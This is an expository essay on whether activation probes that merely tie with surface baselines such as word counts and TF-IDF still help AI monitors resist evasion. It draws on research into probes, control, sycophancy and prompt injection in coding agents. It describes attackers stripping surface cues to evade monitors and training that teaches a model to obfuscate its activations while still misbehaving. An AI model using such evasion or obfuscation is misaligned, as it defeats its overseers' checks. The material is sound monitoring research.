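# Whether a monitor that only matches simple baselines on benchmarks still adds value against evasion

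## The monitors, the baselines and the argument between them

A monitor for a language model scores the model's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers use monitors to catch requests for dangerous help, false answers and deception by the model. Some monitors read the model's internal computations, and on a benchmark these sometimes do no better than a crude rule that counts words. Some researchers would drop a monitor that only matches the word count, while others would keep it because they expect it to still work when someone tries to evade detection, and expect the word count to fail.

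Suppose a team that runs a chat service trains a small classifier on its model's internal states to flag harmful requests. On a labelled test set, the classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.85. (AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks bad cases above good ones; 0.5 is chance.) A colleague then scores each request by its word count. Harmful requests in this test set tend to be long because their writers often put them inside stories, so this rule also reaches 0.85. The team must decide whether the classifier is worth maintaining. Its score doesn't show that it does more than count words, but anyone who learned of the length rule could evade it by writing shorter requests.

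Some published detectors do no better than a simple baseline such as answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates detectors of hallucination, in which language models give fluent but false answers. On Mistral 7B, answer length alone has a mean AUROC of 0.693, and Eigenscore, a measure computed from the model's internal states, has 0.694. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares trained classifiers with a length-only rule for spotting failed responses, and the length rule has the highest AUROC on two models. The classes in a dataset can also differ in length by accident. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a test for specious methodology in which length alone separated the classes very well in one subject area (0.94) and not at all in another (0.49), because the templates behind the texts differed in length.

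### What each monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, for instance, read the activations at layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to find conversations that could lead to significant harm. The simplest probe averages the activations over all the tokens of a text and computes

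score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the average, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the labelled bad examples tend to score high and the harmless ones low.

Averaging over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore also tried a probe that scores every token, smooths the scores along the text and keeps the highest value. A probe of any design adds almost no computation at run time, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway.

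A surface cue is a property of a text that a program can detect without interpreting the text's meaning, such as length, a keyword or a template. A surface baseline is a classifier that uses only such cues and takes little compute. The baselines in *Represented but misread* (2026) give a fair idea of the current range. They are classifiers based on short runs of characters and of words, and another based on 14 statistics that include text length, sentence length, variety of vocabulary and punctuation.

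The most common surface baseline is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It weights each word in a text by the number of times the word occurs there, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the collection is two sentences, "How do I poison the dog?" and "How do I feed the dog?" Five of the six words in each sentence occur in both, so their weight is log(2/2), which is zero. "Poison" and "feed" occur in one sentence each, so their weight is log(2/1), about 0.69. Software packages often adjust the formula so that common words keep a little weight. A simple classifier trained on these weights, with the first sentence labelled harmful, would learn to give higher scores to texts containing "poison", including a question from an owner whose dog has swallowed poison.

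Text monitors are stronger and more expensive. A text monitor is a language model that reads a transcript and judges it. Developers either fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples, or simply prompt it with a question. McKenzie and colleagues prompted their monitor with the conversation and two possible verdicts, and its score depended on which verdict it assigned a higher probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the running cost.

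Some low-compute baselines belong to neither group. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared a probe with a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain those predictions are, and found no statistically clear difference. A reader can't see entropy in the text, so a tie with it raises a somewhat different question from a tie with a word count.

### What a tied score can hide

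AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. The other two measures depend on a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Nine requests are enough to show how these measures can give different results. Four are bad (B) and five are harmless (h). The probe and the length rule from the team's case each rank all nine from highest to lowest score.

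| Monitor | Ranking | AUROC | Detection rate at 0% false alarms | Detection rate at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | B B h B h B h h h | 0.85 | 50% | 75% |
| Length rule | B h B B B h h h h | 0.85 | 25% | 100% |

Four bad requests and five harmless ones make 20 pairs. The probe ranks two of the bad requests above all five harmless ones, the third above four and the last above three. That is 17 correct pairs out of 20, an AUROC of 0.85. The length rule also gets 17 pairs right, but with a different ranking. If the team can tolerate no false alarms, the probe catches two bad requests and the length rule catches one. If it can tolerate one false alarm in five harmless requests, the length rule catches all four and the probe catches three. AUROC doesn't show this difference, or whether the two monitors catch the same requests.

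*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that AUROC averages over many thresholds that no one will use. A deployed monitor has one threshold, and the paper's stated aim is to choose the threshold t that maximises the detection rate R₁(t) while keeping the false-alarm rate R₀(t) within a budget α. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues average an AUROC above 0.91, yet at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent the best of them detects 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best text monitor.

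### Four kinds of pressure

A benchmark is a fixed collection of texts, but a deployed monitor is run on other texts. It matters why those texts differ from the benchmark, because a monitor may withstand one cause of difference and fail under another.

Natural shift is a change in the data that is not caused by attempts at evasion, such as when users begin to paste in longer documents or the service opens in a new country. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs perform poorly when inputs change from short to long. Changing one model setting can also reverse what a signal predicts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that the probability a model gives to its own answer predicted correct answers with reasoning mode off and errors with it on, although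 the model was otherwise identical.

An outsider may also change the text without knowing the monitor. Part of the test data of Cunningham and colleagues came from red-teamers, who attack a system so that its developers learn its weaknesses. These red-teamers did not know about the detectors that the team later tested on the data. Reworded requests from existing datasets are another example. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested monitors on such requests across fifteen models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They describe this as distribution shift and exclude attacks optimised against a monitor from their scope.

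In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns something about what triggers the particular monitor in use, then adjusts the attack and tries again to evade it. Kramár and colleagues include adaptive red-teaming in their tests. Cunningham and colleagues had not yet tested their detectors this way, and they warn readers against taking the results at face value without such a test.

In the remaining case, further training changes the monitored model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and therefore its activations. If a developer penalises the model whenever a probe raises an alarm, training may produce a model that behaves well, or one that misbehaves as before but whose activations no longer trigger the probe. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an essay by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the second result obfuscation.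 Training changes the activations directly, whereas an outsider can change them only through the text, so evidence about outsiders does not settle what training will do.

### The case for keeping the probe

The argument for keeping a monitor that only ties with a surface baseline has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An evader can change surface cues cheaply without giving up the harm.
2. The same evader cannot change internal signals as cheaply.
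3. So a monitor that ties on a benchmark can catch attacks that the baseline misses.

The loose connection between a cue and the harm supports the claim about surface cues. A request for dangerous help is equally dangerous in 20 words or 200, and a writer usually has several words for the same thing. Surface baselines can lose accuracy even without an attacker. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks, especially where the training and test sets share distinctive keywords, but it degrades substantially when the researchers hold those keywords out. Holding them out is a cue-removal test, an evaluation in which the surface cues are deleted, balanced or made misleading without an attacker.

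The claim about internal signals depends on a model having to work out, in its activations, what a harmful request is for before it can help. An evader who disguised the request so thoroughly that the model no longer represented its purpose would presumably get a worse answer. The FAR.AI team makes a similar argument about models in training. It calls internal representations "load-bearing" because a model has difficulty learning entirely new ones late in training, and suppressing the old ones tends to damage its abilities. Ordinary training also puts more pressure on what a model writes than on its internal representations. The team compares probes with text monitors, but its reasoning would also favour a probe over a word count.

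The conclusion requires the probe to respond to something besides the cue, which a tie doesn't rule out. *Trust, but Don't Verify* reports that when the part of the activations that tracked length was removed, its probe's mean AUROC across subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, still far above chance. A probe may also make different mistakes from the monitors beside it. McKenzie and colleagues infer this because a probe and a text monitor together did better than the probe alone, even where the text monitor was the weaker of the two. And since a probe takes so little compute to run, its supporters can argue that a modest chance of catching an attack justifies it.

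### The case for dropping it

The opposing argument starts from the same tie.

4. A monitor that ties with a surface baseline may be reading the same cue, and an evader who removes the cue would then defeat both.
5. A benchmark without an attacker provides no evidence that the monitor would survive an attack.
6. Every extra alarm has a cost.
7. So the team should drop the monitor until a test under attack shows that it catches something the baseline misses.

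Direct evidence supports the suspicion about shared cues. Eigenscore, which tied with answer length in *The Illusion of Progress*, correlates with length at 0.894 on the same model. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that simple word-count classifiers come close to probes at detecting harmful inputs, and infers that both rely on surface patterns. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, TF-IDF comes within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's score for one of two models. Probes have also misfired on single words. One built by McKenzie and colleagues rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they deleted the word "emergency".

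On Mishra and colleagues' reworded requests, TF-IDF ranks harm better than Latent Guard, an earlier monitor built on activations, in all fifteen models. Other probes only match classifiers that use sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence that a model holds internal information only insofar as the probe beats both a TF-IDF classifier and always guessing the more common class.

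Researchers who build probes share the critics' concerns about robustness. McKenzie and colleagues say that linear probes are sensitive to targeted attacks and advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions. Cunningham and colleagues think that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack. They also warn about systems in which a monitor that uses little compute selects which inputs go to a stronger one. An attacker who fools the first monitor avoids the stronger one, so a weak probe in that position could leave the whole system worse off. The FAR.AI essay, though optimistic, lists robustness under adversarial pressure among the things that researchers still have to demonstrate.

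The number of false alarms depends on how many decisions a detector makes as well as on its false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which concerns detectors in industrial plants, gives the example of a detector that makes 2,880 decisions a day: a rate of 0.1 percent means about three false alarms daily, and 1 percent means about 29. At 1 percent, a chat service with a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000. How many are tolerable depends on what an alarm does. McKenzie and colleagues consider false-alarm rates of 20 to 40 percent workable where an alarm only sends the case to a second monitor, but think even their best probe unfit to act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Either way there is a limit, and if the length rule already produces as many false alarms as a team can tolerate, the team would have to raise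 the rule's threshold to make room for the probe's, and risk missing some of what the rule now catches.

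## What it means for a monitor to be redundant

A monitor is redundant when it adds nothing to a named baseline, on a named set of cases and by a named measure. The chat team has a baseline, its length rule, and a set of cases, its labelled requests. It still has to choose a measure. By the four most obvious ones, the probe is redundant if it

- has the same average score as the baseline, for instance the same AUROC;
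- makes the same errors on the same cases;
- catches no additional bad cases when the team runs both monitors at a fixed false-alarm rate;
- tells someone who already knows the baseline's output nothing more about whether a request is bad.

A probe can be redundant by one of these measures and useful by another.

### Equal scores, different errors

Suppose the team's test set contains 100 bad requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and the probe and the length rule each output only yes or no. Each flags 60 of the bad requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so they have the same detection rate (60 percent), false-alarm rate (1 percent) and AUROC. The table shows two ways their flags might overlap.

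| Flagged by | Bad requests | Harmless requests, if the false alarms coincide | Harmless requests, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Length rule only | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Probe only | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 20 | 990 | 980 |

Either way, the probe catches 20 bad requests that the length rule misses. If the false alarms coincide, the team can raise an alarm whenever either monitor flags a request, and catch 80 bad requests instead of 60 while still having 10 false alarms. The probe's marginal detection is the share of the baseline's misses that it catches at a fixed total false-alarm rate. Here it is 20 out of 40, or 50 percent.

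If the false alarms don't coincide, the same policy produces 20 of them. A team that can tolerate only 10 must ignore either the requests that only the probe flags or those that only the length rule flags, so it again catches only 60 bad requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, then, the probe adds nothing, even though its errors differ from the rule's. At 2 percent it catches 20 more bad requests, unless the team could have caught as many by lowering the length rule's threshold. A claim that a monitor is redundant should therefore state the false-alarm rate.

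Averages over several datasets can hide differences in the same way. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues have a mean AUROC close to that of medium-sized text monitors. On one of the six test datasets, a collection of red-teaming prompts, the probes clearly beat every text monitor except those based on Llama-3.3-70B. On another, about mental health, they do worse than almost all the text monitors.

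However, a monitor that makes different errors isn't necessarily useful. A probe could copy the length rule but reverse its answer at random for one request in ten. It would then flag 4 of the 40 bad requests that the rule misses, along with 99 of the 990 harmless requests that the rule lets through. Both shares are 10 percent, so the team would do as well by randomly flagging a tenth of the requests that the rule lets through. The number of extra bad requests a new monitor catches therefore means little without the number of extra false alarms it raises.

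### Information beyond the baseline

Information theory has an exact measure of what the probe adds. Let Y be the label (bad or harmless), B the baseline's output and M the monitor's output. The conditional mutual information of Y and M given B is

I(Y; M | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, M)

where H is uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no label, the uncertainty is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(Y | B) is the average uncertainty about the label for someone who knows only the baseline's output, and H(Y | B, M) is what remains for someone who knows both outputs.

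Suppose half of all 50-word requests are bad. Someone who knows only that a request has 50 words has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is bad. The probe flags half of these requests, and 90 percent of those it flags are bad, compared with 10 percent of the others. Knowing the probe's output reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so at this length the probe supplies about 0.53 bits. If flagged and unflagged requests were equally likely to be bad at every length, I(Y; M | B) would be zero. This is why it is zero for the probe that copies the length rule with random reversals.

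A positive value doesn't guarantee a better alarm. When the false alarms in the table don't coincide, the probe is informative because the requests that both it and the length rule flag are all bad, while a third of those that only the length rule flags are harmless. But the team still gains nothing at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

A monitor can also outperform the team's current rule when its conditional information is zero. Suppose that half the bad requests are very short, half are very long, and the harmless ones lie in between. The current rule flags only long requests, so it misses half the bad ones. A probe that responds to any unusual length would catch them all. Its output depends only on the word count, so its conditional information given the word count is zero. The team could get the same improvement by adding a second threshold to the rule. Zero conditional information means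 that the best possible use of the baseline would do as well as the monitor, but the team may not be using the baseline that way.

A monitor can even score at chance and still be informative. For example, the meaning of Althoubi's confidence signal reversed when the reasoning mode changed, so in a log that mixed the two modes evenly, confidence could have an AUROC near 0.5. It would still be useful to anyone who knew the mode.

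A team can't calculate I(Y; M | B) directly when M is a set of activations, because it would need the true probability of harm for every possible combination of thousands of numbers. It has to train classifiers and compare them. *Conditional probing* (2021) contrasts two ways of doing this. One is to train a classifier on the activations and another on the baseline, and subtract the second score from the first. The other is to train both classifiers with access to the baseline. The first of these also receives the activations, while the second receives a constant, such as a list of zeros, in their place. The difference between them estimates

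H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A)

where A stands for the activations and the subscript V means that the reader can use only a certain family of classifiers, such as linear ones. The activations earn no credit here for repeating what the baseline already supplies. Subtracting separate scores, by contrast, gives zero for every tie, including the tie in the table where the probe raises detection from 60 to 80 percent.

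*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies the idea to numerical targets, measuring the gain as a difference in R², the share of the target's variation that a predictor accounts for. It divides this gain by the headroom, which is the difference between the R² that the full input allows and the R² that the baseline information allows. If the baseline reaches 0.6, adding the activations raises this to 0.7, and the full input would allow 0.8, then the activations supply half of the headroom. The paper also shows that, at least with ideal predictors and unlimited data, comparing the activations alone with the baseline can understate what they add to it but not overstate it. The comparison understates their contribution when the activations have lost information that the baseline retains. So a probe that ties with a baseline, or even loses to it, may still add information.

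### Combining probes with other monitors

McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with word counts, and also tested a probe together with a text monitor. For the first comparison, they trained several versions of a TF-IDF classifier on the same synthetic conversations as the probe. The best version used a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, but it did far worse than the probe on the outside test datasets. Yet word counts alone classified 88.9 percent of the synthetic training data correctly, with words such as "crisis" pointing to high stakes and "minor" or "whiskers" to low stakes. A comparison on the synthetic data alone would therefore have made word counts look better than they did on the outside datasets.

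The probe in this comparison was an attention probe. It learns two lists of weights, θ_q and θ_v, and applies both to the activations a of every token. The first determines how much each token counts, and the second how high-stakes it looks:

score = σ( Σ softmax(θ_q · a) × (θ_v · a) )

The softmax turns the tokens' values into shares that add up to 1. This lets the probe give most of the weight to a few important words in a long text, although it can weight the wrong ones. In one example, the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the request low-stakes.

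For the combinations, the probe scored every conversation. A text monitor then scored the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, where the researchers assumed the probe was least certain. These conversations received the average of the two scores, and the rest kept the probe's score. The researchers varied the share sent to the text monitor from 10 to 100 percent.

Many of the combinations had a higher mean AUROC than either monitor alone, including the probe paired with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B or with a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which was weaker than the probe. Sending 40 percent of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was enough to match the score it achieved alone on all of them. The two exceptions used prompted monitors. Adding the probe to a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest text monitor, saved computation but did not raise the best score, and adding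 a prompted Gemma-3-1B to the probe made the result much worse than the probe alone.

The failure with Gemma-3-1B doesn't prove that its scores were uninformative. An average weights both monitors equally, so a poor one worsens the result, whereas a classifier trained on both scores could learn to give the poor one less weight. Where averaging helped, the two monitors probably do hold complementary information, but averaging two imprecise measurements of the same cue also improves the result, because some of the random errors cancel. A gain from combining monitors is therefore weak evidence that they respond to different cues, which is what matters if an attacker removes one of the cues.

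McKenzie and colleagues did not report combining the probe with TF-IDF, and they measured the combinations they did report by AUROC, not at a fixed false-alarm rate. A later paper, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fills both gaps. On high-stakes inputs from the same benchmark, it reports nearly equal AUROC for a word-based baseline (0.940) and a probe (0.945). But at thresholds set for at most 5 percent false alarms, the two together detect 64 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for the baseline alone and 50 percent for the probe alone. The actual false-alarm rates were all below 1 percent but not identical, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. The word-based baseline also came much closer to the probe than it did in the original study, so whether a monitor is judged redundant can evidently depend on how the baseline is built and tested.

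The original study did not settle whether some dangerous states can be detected only by examining activations. If there are no such states, a probe's only advantage over a good enough reader of the text would be that it uses less compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that their probe used roughly a millionth of the compute of the text monitors it matched.

### The information ceiling

There is a mathematical argument that activations can never add anything to the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states it as a proposition. Let O be everything observable when the monitor makes its decision, and suppose that O includes everything the model has processed. The model's weights are fixed, and it computes its activations from O by a fixed procedure f, so A = f(O). Then

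I(Y; A | O) = 0

Anyone who knows the text O and the function f can calculate the activations A = f(O), so A can't reduce their uncertainty about anything. Any decision rule h(A) that uses activations is also a rule that uses the text, because h(A) = h(f(O)). So if a probe can catch a request, some procedure that starts from the text alone can catch it too. This holds even when the label concerns the model's future behavior, such as whether it will follow a malicious instruction.

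The result limits what activations can add for a reader with unlimited ability. As the paper notes, a probe may still be useful in practice because a text classifier of limited size may be unable to learn f from the same number of examples or with the same amount of computation. Similarly, the number 2,701 fully determines its prime factors, 37 and 73, so listing them would give a perfect calculator no new information, but it would save most people the work of finding them.

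A reader may also not know the weights. A company that uses another company's model through an online service sees the text but can't compute f. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the same text may produce different activations and behaviour, and the activations would reveal something about which model is running. O then no longer determines A, so the equation fails. It also fails if O omits something the model received, such as hidden instructions from the developer.

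The most important gap for the chat team is the one between O and a length count. A length rule gives the same score to the two six-word questions about poisoning and feeding the dog, but a model processes different words and computes different activations. TF-IDF separates those questions, but not "the nurse warned the patient" from "the patient warned the nurse", because it discards word order. If B is a length count or a TF-IDF score, the ceiling on what the activations can add is

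I(Y; A | B) ≤ I(Y; O | B)

Activations can add at most what a perfect reading of the full text would add to the baseline. If the baseline is a word count, that could be nearly everything worth knowing about a request. This limit is therefore not a reason to treat a probe as redundant with a surface baseline, but it does restrict what anyone can claim for a probe over the best possible text monitor.

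### Claims that the transcript does not settle

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, approaches the same limit from the other side and asks where an internal monitor could have an advantage. The paper considers a monitor that reads X, which may be a transcript, an activation or something else that the model's run determines. X settles a claim if the claim is true of every run that would have given the monitor the same reading. In symbols, the settled claims are

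A_X(x) = ⋂ { claims true of run π : X(π) = x }

where a run π includes the model's weights, its input and its computation. In this formula A stands for a set of claims, not for activations.

Suppose a user asks about trademark compliance. The transcript settles the claim that the user asks about trademarks, because that claim is true in every run with the same transcript. It may not settle whether the model intends to give a misleading answer, because two models with the same transcript so far could have different plans. Denamganaï concludes that an internal monitor can beat a transcript monitor only on claims that the transcript does not settle. This condition holds strictly only if the internal monitor also reads the transcript. A monitor that reads only activations may do worse on settled claims, because activations need not preserve every detail of the text.

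This seems to contradict the information ceiling, the argument that the text leaves nothing for activations to add. But that argument assumes a reader who knows the weights and can repeat the model's computation, including its plans. Denamganaï's definition allows any run that fits the transcript, including runs of models with different weights. In practice, a text monitor is usually a different model from the one it watches and cannot repeat that model's computation, so its position is closer to the one Denamganaï describes.

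The condition also assumes that the transcript monitor extracts all the relevant information from the text. Word counts don't, so a probe can easily beat them even on questions that can be answered from the transcript. Whether a conversation is high-stakes is one such question. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o label their test conversations from the text and removed the ambiguous ones. The same model with the same instructions would therefore make almost no errors on their benchmark, apart from some randomness in its answers. A benchmark built this way can show that a probe beats word counts or takes little compute, but it can't show that activations contain information missing from the text.

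Denamganaï's own experiment has this limitation too. It used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in English and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstructing model stood in for a human monitor and scored each description by how closely its reconstruction matched the real activation. It scored the true description higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false description differed from the true one in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the true one scored higher in only 60.2 percent of comparisons, and the 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent includes chance. Denamganaï acknowledges that anyone with the transcript could have rejected the false claims, so the experiment does not show how well such a tool would do on a model's plans or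 intentions.

### What the original computations add

A direct test requires a label that the transcript doesn't settle. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) labeled cases by whether the model would have given a different answer without a hint. They ran each question with and without the hint, and kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer when it saw the hint. A case is positive if the model answered differently without the hint. The monitor sees only the run with the hint, where a model that was swayed by the hint and one that would have given the same answer anyway produce the same kind of transcript.

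The main task tests sycophancy. The model reads an anecdote whose writer asks whether they were in the wrong, and a hint about which answer the user favours. The second task simulates a coding agent. The model retrieves a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it, but an injected note claims that a human reviewer has already approved the change. In both tasks the model must answer immediately with a single token, so the monitor has no written reasoning to read. The sycophancy task covers four models (Qwen3-14B and 32B, and Gemma-4-12B and 31B). The coding task covers only the two smaller ones, because the larger two accepted or rejected almost every change.

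The monitors were small sets of additional weights, attached to the model and active only after it had answered. They used the stored results of the earlier computation to answer the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" To check that such a monitor can read information that appears only in activations, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it. The monitors learned to identify which had been done, even though nothing in the text revealed it.

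Oldfield and colleagues then altered what the monitors could read. One monitor received the original computations. The others received computations that the same model produced from an altered version of the transcript:

- In the paraphrased control, another language model reworded the anecdote. In the coding task, the tool's output also changed format.
- In the serialized control, the words stayed the same, but the whole exchange appeared inside a single user message, with tags to mark who had written what.
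- In the system-prompted control, the words and the chat format stayed the same, but an added instruction told the model that it was looking at a replay of a finished conversation.

The researchers trained and tested a separate monitor on each version and had each one predict what happened in the original run. They also tested two simpler methods. One asked the model the question directly, without any training. The other used the answer margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. This method relies on the assumption that a model which only narrowly prefers the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. The table gives the mean AUROC over five training runs on the sycophancy task.

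| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased control | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized control | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted control | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
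| Gain over the strongest control | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The monitor with the original computations has the highest mean on every model, but its gain over the strongest control never exceeds 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the 95 percent intervals for its gains over the serialized and system-prompted controls include zero. On the coding task, its gain over the strongest control is 0.011 for Qwen3-14B and 0.009 for Gemma-4-12B. The answer margin on that task is close to chance for Qwen3-14B (0.56) but slightly better than the monitor for Gemma-4-12B (0.82 against 0.80), although this difference is uncertain.

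These results fit the information ceiling well. The serialized and system-prompted controls contain every word of the original exchange, and the monitor is inside the same model, so it has both the text and the weights. A reader with unlimited ability could reconstruct the original computations from the text and weights, and would gain nothing from seeing them. The monitors in the experiment had limited ability, and seeing the original computations raised their scores by 0.004 to 0.014. The gain is small in absolute terms, but for Qwen3-32B it covers roughly a third of the distance between the strongest control and a perfect score.

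The original computations also matter more in some cases than the average suggests. In about 13 to 17 percent of the sycophancy test cases, rewording the anecdote changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and so changed the label. All the monitors did worse on these cases, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor with the original computations had the highest mean on all four models, often by a comparatively large lead. The same pattern appeared in the coding task. A record of what the model computed from the original wording is apparently harder to replace when behaviour depends on that exact wording.

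For Qwen3-14B, the researchers also trained monitors to predict, from the run without the hint, whether a given hint would change the answer. The original computations helped here too, so their value doesn't depend on watching the model give in to the hint. The study doesn't establish why they help, and the researchers caution that results for a choice between two answers may not extend to complex behaviour over long tasks.

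All three controls are themselves monitors that read activations, and none is a surface baseline. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the chat team's probe is redundant with a length rule. It does suggest that running the same model on the same words again can recover most of what a probe reads. That would make a probe nearly redundant with a very capable reader that takes a lot of compute, but the probe could still detect a great deal that a word count misses.

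## Whether redundancy on a benchmark carries over to an attack

A probe that adds nothing to the baseline on a benchmark may still add something under attack, even if the two agree on every request in the benchmark. The benchmark shows redundancy only on the cases it contains, and an attacker produces cases it lacks. Redundancy on the benchmark is therefore not enough to justify dropping the probe.

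### Two monitors that always agree

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 90 percent of the harmful requests in the chat team's benchmark contain a surface cue, such as a stock opening phrase, and so do 1 percent of the harmless ones. The baseline flags any request that contains the cue. The probe flags any request that produces a certain pattern, the internal signal, in the model's activations. On this benchmark the cue and the signal always occur together, so the two monitors flag the same requests. Each has a detection rate of 90 percent, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and an AUROC of 0.945. The probe is redundant by all four measures defined earlier.

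An attacker now removes the cue from every harmful request but still asks for the same help. The internal signal remains in a fraction r of the requests that had it.

| What the request has | Harmless, benchmark | Harmful, benchmark | Harmful, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and signal | 1% | 90% | 0% |
| Signal only | 0% | 0% | 90% × r |
| Cue only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 99% | 10% | 100% − 90% × r |

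The baseline catches none of the attacked requests, and the probe catches 0.9r of them. That is 63 percent if r is 0.7, 90 percent if r is 1, and nothing if r is 0. (A complete failure of the baseline is the extreme case.)

The benchmark contains no request with the signal but without the cue, so its results would be the same for every value of r. In the notation of probability,

P(r | benchmark) ∝ P(benchmark | r) × P(r)

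and P(benchmark | r) doesn't depend on r. Whatever the team believed about r before it ran the benchmark, it should believe afterwards. A benchmark with a million requests of the same kind would not help either, because the "signal only" row would still be empty.

The team therefore can't conclude from the tie whether the probe would catch anything under attack, since r could be as low as 0 or as high as 1. The probe might survive an attack, but any reason to think this likely has to come from outside the benchmark, such as the argument that a model must represent what a request is for before it can help.

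The example assumes that the cue and the signal are different things, but a real team would see only that the two monitors agree on every request. They are certain to agree if the probe reads the cue itself, but if it reads something else, they agree on every request only by coincidence or because the benchmark's builders wrote all the harmful requests from one template. Suppose the team starts out thinking the probe is equally likely to read the cue or something else, and that in the second case the monitors would still agree completely on one benchmark in five. After seeing complete agreement, the team should put the odds at 5 to 1 that the probe reads the cue. Complete agreement is therefore some evidence for a low r. Equal AUROC is much weaker evidence, since two monitors can have the same AUROC and still disagree on individual requests.

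*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measures what a probe adds by subtracting the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy. In the example, this difference is zero whether r is 0 or 1. This measure is a reasonable guard against premature claims about what a model represents, but it doesn't predict how well a probe will do against an attacker.

A lead on the benchmark doesn't determine r either. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that the probe beats TF-IDF by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B, and infers that the activations hold at least some structure that the text alone does not reveal. But the lead could come from a cue that TF-IDF doesn't capture, such as word order, and an attacker might remove that cue too.

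### Underspecification

The chat team's difficulty is an example of a more general problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting values, determine which of these models the developer gets, and the models can behave very differently on other data.

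The simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster can estimate only this difference from early case counts. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the standard model, the first disease peaks with about 30 percent of the population infectious at once, and the second with about 5 percent. The forecaster couldn't tell which peak to expect even with more precise counts from the first weeks.

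The same thing happens in large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

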